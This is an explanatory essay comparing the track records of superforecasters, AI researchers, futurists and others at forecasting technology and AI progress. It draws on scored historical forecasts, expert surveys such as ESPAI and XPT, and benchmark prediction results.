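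An engineer may not notice the difference between engineering and forecasting. Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. People can't tell from the inside whether their confidence comes from skill, and success at short-term tasks can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A brilliant engineer may feel as sure that AGI is five years away, or fifty, as they do when they correctly identify a bug.

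But superforecasters haven't practised on AGI either. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasts close to impossible for anyone. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but in his earlier studies hardly anyone did much better than chance at five years, and those who did still couldn't beat simple extrapolation. The conditions that give us good reason to distrust experts' intuitions about AGI are therefore a poor reason to prefer superforecasters' intuitions.

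Subject knowledge sometimes improves long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would have nuclear weapons up to 25 years later, and the last forecasts came due in 2022. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the probability that a forecaster rated a country that got the bomb as likelier to do so than one that didn't; guessing would score 0.5. On the 25-year questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, a larger gap than on the shorter-range questions. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly, which AI does not.

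### The outside view

Superforecasters often begin with the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. The Good Judgment Project's training particularly recommended this for a first estimate, according to Edge (2015). For instance, someone planning a kitchen renovation would ask how long their neighbours' renovations took before thinking about their own builder.

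Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, shows how this is done in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One question asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be driverless. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread, and assumed that the share would double every year:

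2027: 0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

The median expert on the panel said 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that the experts focused on how fast AI was improving and thought too little about regulators and factories.

The method depends on choosing a comparison class, the set of past cases that count as similar. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues mention the view that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as unique depends on how one defines the class. AI fits into several classes that give very different dates.

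Suppose human-level AI is like other ambitious research goals, which people pursue for a long time without knowing whether they are close. Researchers have been trying since 1956, without success for 70 years. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which uses only the length of the wait, the chance of success in the next *n* years is *n* ÷ (*n* + 71). That gives a 12% chance within ten years, 26% within 25, and 50% by 2097.

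AI could also belong with general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. If deep learning takes the same forty years from its breakthrough in 2012, it will be in general use in the early 2050s, though this is a forecast of adoption rather than capability.

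A third option is to treat AI as a quantity on a steady exponential trend, like the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong and Sotala give Ray Kurzweil's forecasts as an example. In April 2026, METR's time horizon was about twelve doublings short of three working years. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would reach three years in late 2031. With Kokotajlo's lower bar of one year and a doubling every four months, the date would be late 2029. These dates are for an automated coder, not AGI, but they are still more than sixty years before 2097.

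A forecaster can combine the classes but has to decide how much weight to give each. Say the research-goal class gives a 12% chance by 2036 and the trend gives 80%. Weighting them equally gives 46%, and weighting the research-goal class three times as heavily gives 29%. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show which weighting is right.

The choice of reference class depends largely on Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting when hard work and money will finish a job, but very bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. The exponential trend is the right class if AI mostly needs more chips, data and engineering, and research goals are a better one if it needs a conceptual breakthrough. Which of these it needs is a question about AI itself, so the outsider ends up asking the experts. Interviews by Field and colleagues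 showed that lab researchers and academics give different answers.

Mayland had this problem with another question, whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one since the prizes began in 2000, and he reckoned the problems had been around for about a hundred years on average. That record suggests a very low chance. But early in 2025 Demis Hassabis had said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving one, and Mayland had to decide whether to believe him. He calls this part of forecasting "a bullshit filter, essentially". He gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the panel's superforecasters and experts were both at about 20%.

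OpenAI, rather than Hassabis's own company, published its solution to one of the problems in September 2026, within months of the date he had suggested. The question can't resolve in AI's favour before autumn 2028, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Even so, Mayland was right to give an insider's claim more weight than a century of slow progress.

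### Whether a record in politics carries over to AI

The main objection to trusting superforecasters on AI is that they earned their records on other kinds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the tournament questions were mostly about world politics and looked between a month and a year ahead. Over a few months, most governments stay in power and most tense borders stay peaceful, so someone who starts by assuming little will change and adjusts slightly will often do well. In AI, the same habit can produce forecasts that are badly wrong. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will grow from 90 minutes to 12 hours in a year.

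A careful forecaster can partly avoid this mistake by assuming that the growth rate, rather than the level, will stay the same, as Mayland did with driverless cars. But that assumption also fails when growth speeds up, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it did in 2026. Recognising early that a trend is about to change probably takes knowledge of the field, and superforecasters in the 2022 XPT underestimated AI's progress.

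Defenders of superforecasters reply that these forecasters can learn the field and revise their estimates quickly. They can understand the evidence well enough to judge it without knowing how to build a neural network, and they have less pride or money invested in any particular answer. Newcomers can even have an advantage. Tetlock recalls a former deputy director of the CIA saying that the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was collapsing were new to the subject, while the veterans were slowest. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel also revised their AGI dates in 2026.

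Still, good forecasters don't always revise enough. In the IARPA tournament, reacting too little to news was a bigger source of error than reacting too much. In the XPT, superforecasters and specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity, including AI, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the threats were distant and participants had only arguments to go on, whereas a new benchmark result is hard to dispute. But revising after each result only keeps a forecaster up to date, and people want a timeline so they can prepare.

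The Arb review suggests looking for capable machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and then choosing among them by their scores. Such people would know what a new training method can do and have practice in making numerical forecasts. The reviewers thought that expertise, basic training and regular practice might be enough to match the best forecasters, but they gave this only a 33% chance.

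## Whether past forecasts of technology and of AI bear out experts

Stories like Wilbur Wright's can't show how often experts misjudge a technology. A fairer test is to check every forecast on a list of old ones. Several researchers have done this for technology in general, and a few have tried it for AI, where people have been predicting dates since the 1950s.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

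In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and it came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% passed. The judges gave top marks to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

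Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this means chances of roughly 17% to 83%, so they must have put everything on the main list above 83%. If they gave each prediction 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was

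(0.45 × 0.01) + (0.55 × 0.81) = 0.45

They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy at the time, takes a kinder view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He argues that overconfident forecasters can still have something useful to say, and that people who get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right do know something about the future. That may be true of Kahn and Wiener, but nobody in 1967 asked other well-informed people to judge the same hundred ideas, so it's hard to know how many were obvious.

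About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing and communication had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and anyone in 1967 could see it. Forecasters in those fields could extend an existing trend, which wasn't possible for predictions such as hibernation.

### Why the hit rates run from 14% to 76%

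Other researchers have scored larger or more recent sets of forecasts, with very different results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead, 38–39% passed, compared with 14% of longer ones.

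Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, expanded the study in 2012 and again found that technology forecasts did worse beyond ten years. But this drop did not appear in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which applied the 30% rule to 16 documents from 1964 to 2000. These documents contained 761 checkable forecasts on many subjects, all for at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team established what had happened for 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) passed. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for ten. The long-range technology forecasts passed 37% of the time, more than twice the rate in the earlier study, even though the same firm applied the same rule. Much of the difference probably comes from which documents the researchers chose.

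*The Year 2000* was among the 16 documents. Mullins's team could check 32 of its forecasts and judged 12 correct (37.5%), a little below Albright's 45%. Albright scored only the list of innovations, so the two figures cover slightly different predictions.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much higher hit rate. They searched for publications from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020, and took 81 forecasts from five sources, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked the forecasts in subjects they knew, allowing partial credit, and gave an average mark of 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information scored highest. Those about sensors, communications and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

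Their standard was also easier to meet. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or used it experimentally at any time up to 2020. Suppose someone wrote in 1996 that armies would have a certain guided shell by 2020, and the first one worked in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the shell arrived 15 years early and the rule allows a margin of about seven years.

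| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
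| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A working system somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average mark) |

Bad technology forecasts are therefore common, but it's less clear how many err in the same direction as Wilbur Wright's. Both Fye's group and Mullins found that forecasters put events too late about as often as too early. But Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that eventually happened. A forecast of human hibernation by 2000 was far too optimistic but is left out of that comparison, so the comparison undercounts optimistic mistakes.

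Most of these studies also leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may be in as much trouble as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did look for misses in the "breakthrough technologies" picked by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. Only four of the picks had reached sales of more than $10 billion, and Funk found eight big sellers that the magazine had missed. This tests only one magazine, so nobody has good figures for how often experts overlook a technology that is close.

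### Whether expertise helped

The oldest and most direct test is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Accuracy depended much more on which field the prediction was about. A textbook section, *12.4 Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, gives Wise's results by field, which range from 18% right for housing to 78% for the most accurate field.

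This is worrying for anyone who wants to defer to experts, but it doesn't support deferring to anyone else, because the non-experts did no better. Many of the non-experts had probably followed the subject closely, since they had made predictions that survived for Wise to find. Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between people who predicted change and those who predicted no change. If experts' pessimism had usually been a mistake, the people who predicted no change should have done worse.

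Mullins compared forecasting methods rather than forecasters. When forecasters extended a measured trend, 48% of their forecasts passed (38 of 80). When they collected the opinions of experts, 16% passed (10 of 61). These figures don't show that experts in general forecast badly, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. Some of the report's forecasts were so vague that Mullins's team struggled to mark them. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

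Half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural populations, which is a different task from predicting inventions. NASA's trend forecasts passed 68% of the time, while the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's passed only 20% of the time. The NASA staff who drew those trends were experts too, so the comparison is better evidence about how to use expertise than about whether to trust it.

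In the earlier study, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the difference between judging how hard a problem is and how fast a field will move. Mullins also cites research from 1983 in which experts made quantitative forecasts less accurate by reviewing and adjusting them. For AI, these findings suggest asking researchers whether current methods can reach some ability, then using measured trends to predict when.

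### When trends mislead

The record of professional futurists shows that people who extend a trend without understanding it can forecast very badly. The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made too few clear predictions for a meaningful score. Kaku is a physicist who had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, but most of his predictions were about fields other than his own.

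Kurzweil based his forecasts on exponential trends. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, but Luu found that the figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow faster and faster. Engineers at the time already expected the old methods of speeding up chips to run into trouble, and lecturers were teaching this to undergraduates, so an expert could have told him that the trend might not continue.

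Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject separates good predictors from bad ones. For example, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's leaders predicted the future of the internet very well in memos from the 1990s. But Luu acknowledges choosing these people from memory because they had done well, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer had as much inside information as Microsoft's earlier leaders, yet he said there was "no chance" the iPhone would win a significant market share.

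The research consultancy Arb tried to avoid selecting forecasters for having been right. At Karnofsky's request, it scored predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. Its researchers searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and marked the predictions with help from contractors. Excluding ambiguous cases, 44% of Asimov's predictions were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. For predictions that had looked difficult at the time, the figures were 48%, 58% and 6%. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover.

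Asimov and Clarke did about as well as Kahn and Wiener, who had the support of a research institute. This doesn't prove that the two pairs were equally skilled, because they predicted different things and a cautious forecaster can score well without knowing much. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly against people who had made rash claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by one month.

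### Scorers who disagree about the same predictions

Hit rates also depend on who grades the predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) had been correct or nearly so. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Luu held predictions to their wording, whereas Diamandis's total included 12 that were a year or two off. Those 12 explain only a little of the gap, so the two must also have disagreed about whether many of the others had come true.

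A better-documented dispute concerns Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. More than thirty volunteers marked 105 of them on a scale from "true" to "false", with "weakly true" and "weakly false" in between. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the results, pooled all the marks, and Karnofsky cites the finding that 52% were "false". Luu objected to pooling them because the volunteers had marked different numbers of predictions, and preferred to work out a result for each prediction first. Kurzweil's score then varies almost fivefold depending on the method. He got three predictions right if a prediction counts as true when its average mark rounds to "true", six using the median mark, and 14 using the most common mark.

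In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser lists further problems. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to care about accuracy, since nobody planned to check. Mullins reports that every major forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser isn't convinced by how the study estimated a guesser's score. Nobody knows how often a guesser would be right about a forecast like "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988".

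### What AI's founders predicted

The record of AI forecasts begins with Herbert Simon, who said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years computers would win the chess championship and write music that critics found beautiful. His colleague Allen Newell coauthored the version published in 1958, so the forecasts are his as well.

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the passage in context and found it less extreme than it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services. Simon was therefore not predicting HLMI in ESPAI's sense, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. But his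 prediction that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980 was badly wrong.

Marvin Minsky said in 1961, at 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he made a bolder forecast, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which means by the early 1990s if a generation is about 25 years.

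Minsky may never have made his best-known forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers also complained of invented quotations, and the article has many obvious mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Minsky later said that around that time he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that human-level AI would take between four and four hundred years. He may have misremembered this in his own favor, because the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing this range is from 1981.

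The mathematician I. J. Good, who gave dates for AI more often than most, guessed in 1962 that machines would reach human intelligence and go on to transform science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date.

Other experts were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer from any that existed. Two years later he made a good forecast when he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early publications in AI contained no view on how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence. The researchers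 who did publish dates may have been the most optimistic, and their forecasts are the ones people still quote.

### Michie's survey

The first known survey of AI experts supports this suspicion. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists, all working in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the number who chose each answer:

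| Time until adult human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Only one of the 63 people in this table expected human-level AI within ten years, and the most common answer was more than fifty. If *Life* had quoted Minsky accurately, he would have been almost alone in his forecast. Darrach also claimed that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", which is hard to reconcile with these answers.

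The survey can't show that the field had always been so cautious. Researchers had already faced some disappointments by 1972, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. Michie's respondents also had only a few answers to choose from, so someone who expected AI in thirty years had to pick twenty or fifty.

Still, the survey suggests that an AI researcher who publishes a date is a poor guide to what other AI researchers think. Published dates also became rare. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. So the claim that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines in twenty years ever since the 1950s is false.

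### The missing column of experts

In 2012 a paper appeared to settle whether experts know more than other people about AI's timing. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 said when it would reach human level. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. The two then compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts, and found that they looked almost identical. Both kinds of predictor favoured dates 16 to 25 years away:

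Experts: 21 of 62, or 34%

Non-experts: 13 of 33, or 39%

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines. Fifteen of the predictions they examined had already failed, and these looked much like the rest.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts later used the same data for other work, and reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. Sotala thought they must have misread the label, and he and Armstrong accepted that the finding rested on a mistake.

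"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on the unexplained judgement of an expert, who could be the person making the prediction or someone that person cited. An AI researcher who gave reasons, such as the leading theorist Marcus Hutter, therefore went into the "non-expert" group. The "expert" group included journalists who quoted AI researchers, such as Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article.

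Some people were in both groups. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber had each made several predictions, some with reasons and some without. This overlap would make the groups look more alike, but the repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data. Grace also counted about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group. The labels partly matched real expertise, but not closely enough to support the conclusion.

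Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who were neither AI researchers nor futurists expected AI much later than the other groups did. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, probably because of self-selection. But the data are sparse, and a difference between experts and others doesn't show which of them is right.

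Even if the labels had been correct, the data wouldn't have supported the original claim. With groups of 62 and 33, the margin of error on the gap between 34% and 39% is about 20 percentage points in either direction, so Armstrong and Sotala couldn't rule out a large difference between experts and non-experts.

The finding that predictions cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 (36%) in that range, still holds because it doesn't depend on the labels. Forecasters may favor twenty years, as people often say, because it is soon enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes the evidence for such a bias as weak. The collection also isn't a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser looked at 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit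 group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews.

The finding that forecasters disagree widely also still holds. Their predictions often differed by fifty years, so many must be wrong by decades, though the average could still be useful.

The withdrawn claim is still in circulation, including in the abstract of the copy on Open Philanthropy's website. AI Impacts, where Grace found the mistake, still listed the claim among reasons to doubt AI forecasts when it updated the page in 2020, though it warned that the finding was in doubt. People who want to dismiss AI experts can easily find the paper and miss the correction. Defenders of experts could also read too much into the correction, which removed one piece of evidence against experts but supplied none in their favour.

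### Forecasts that could only fail

A more basic problem with old AI forecasts is that, until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have been too early. Simon, Minsky and Good all gave dates that could be checked within a few decades, but a researcher who said "two hundred years" in 1960 can't be proved wrong until 2160 unless AI comes sooner. The fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data therefore can't show that AI forecasters are usually too optimistic, because forecasts that were too pessimistic can't be identified until AI arrives.

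Michie's survey partly avoids this problem, because it recorded the cautious answers along with the bold ones. Seventeen of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 37 expected it within 50. If we treat these shares as probabilities (a rough substitute, since Michie didn't ask how confident anyone was), the group gave a 27% chance by 1992 and a 59% chance by 2022. Hardly anyone would say that computers had the intelligence of an adult human by either date, so the Brier scores are

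By 1992: (0.27 − 0)² ≈ 0.07

By 2022: (0.59 − 0)² ≈ 0.35

The first score is good, but the second is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. As a group, AI researchers in 1972 were sensible about the next twenty years and too optimistic about the next fifty. These are only two results, and they depend on each other, since AI that hadn't arrived by 2022 can't have arrived by 1992. Nobody seems to have surveyed psychologists, economists or the public on the same question at the time, so we can't say whether any of them would have done better.

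## Who came closest on AI progress since 2016

Since 2016, researchers have asked people working in AI, superforecasters and the public precise questions about AI, and enough of those questions now have answers to compare the groups. From 2022 onwards, nearly everyone underestimated progress, and the groups differed mostly in how much they underestimated it.

### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

The 2016 ESPAI asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, checked the answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the median researcher expected and six were late, so the forecasts weren't consistently too early or too late. The researchers got the year right for both the history essay and winning at poker. Only one result fell outside their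 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

The 2016 researchers look less accurate when judged by Brier score. A later analysis gave them 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Someone who chose at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would average 0.36. If all the researchers' predicted waits had been 1.5 times as long, their score would have worsened to 0.26, and if the waits had been shorter by the same factor, it would have been 0.29.

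AI Impacts asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and only 45 of the respondents had taken part before. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones had happened by mid-2023, all sooner than the median respondent had predicted. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. A few had happened before the survey went out. For example, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

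ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it met five of the nine milestones. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something AI could already do, but that doesn't excuse these forecasts, since ChatGPT wasn't out when they made them.

Alexander suspects that researchers were mostly reporting how hard each task felt. Someone who always says that a fairly hard task is six years away will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI masters the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both. The surveys partly fit this explanation. In the six years between them, the median forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. If researchers had been tracking real progress and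 nothing had surprised them, it would have stayed the same. Researchers in 2022 were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their order and the real one.

The 2016 survey also deserves a lower mark because Alexander scored it in 2023, before AI had reached the hardest milestones. The median researcher in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026, and Alexander's score leaves out that forty-year error. The researchers did well on tasks that AI was about to learn, but very badly on at least one that they thought was remote.

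Hobbyist forecasters also found AI hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often such things had happened before, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions (0.88 points, against 1.25 for all questions). AI may be harder to predict than elections and wars, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

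### The 2022 tournament

The XPT put the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts, which makes it a better comparison than ESPAI. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned what AI could do. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

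| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast of something that came true, the Brier scores are

Superforecasters: (0.907² + 0.928² + 0.799² + 0.977²) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.82

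Domain experts: (0.786² + 0.75² + 0.565² + 0.914²) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.58

Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% to everything, but the experts were clearly less wrong. It's harder to say how much this should count against superforecasters, because the four results are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones. Language models improved at nearly everything at once, and anyone who didn't expect that was bound to get all four wrong.

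Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts lost their advantage on other subjects, such as climate technology, where they overestimated progress more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

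In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI specialists' accuracy in the table may therefore come from the optimism people tend to have about their own subject, rather than from knowledge of AI.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also did well. Individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to beat the no-change rule, though only weakly, but not the trend rule. The institute points out that the questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A sample of educated members of the public also took part and did far worse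 than everyone else, with accuracy that would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the main participants.

### AI enthusiasts on the year 2025

The best set of benchmark forecasts came from a survey on what would happen in 2025, run by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. It recruited people through social media and its newsletter, and they were not senior experts or, for the most part, superforecasters. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. According to the research group Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers ESPAI surveyed did.

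| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
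| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24% in the company's own test. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, those made after it were about 10% too high, and the two errors happened to average out.

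But the respondents' ranges were also good, and luck is a less likely explanation for that. Some respondents gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, and the average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires. On revenue, only 58% did. Epoch AI thinks part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave people a starting figure that was several months out of date. But even with the right starting figure, the growth rates respondents expected would have put their forecasts well below the actual revenue.

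The survey's respondents did less well on questions about danger. OpenAI used to rate its models' risk in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the median estimates a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

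People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results very slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, even though AI progressed quickly that year. The difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still doubt that test results are strong evidence about human-level AI.

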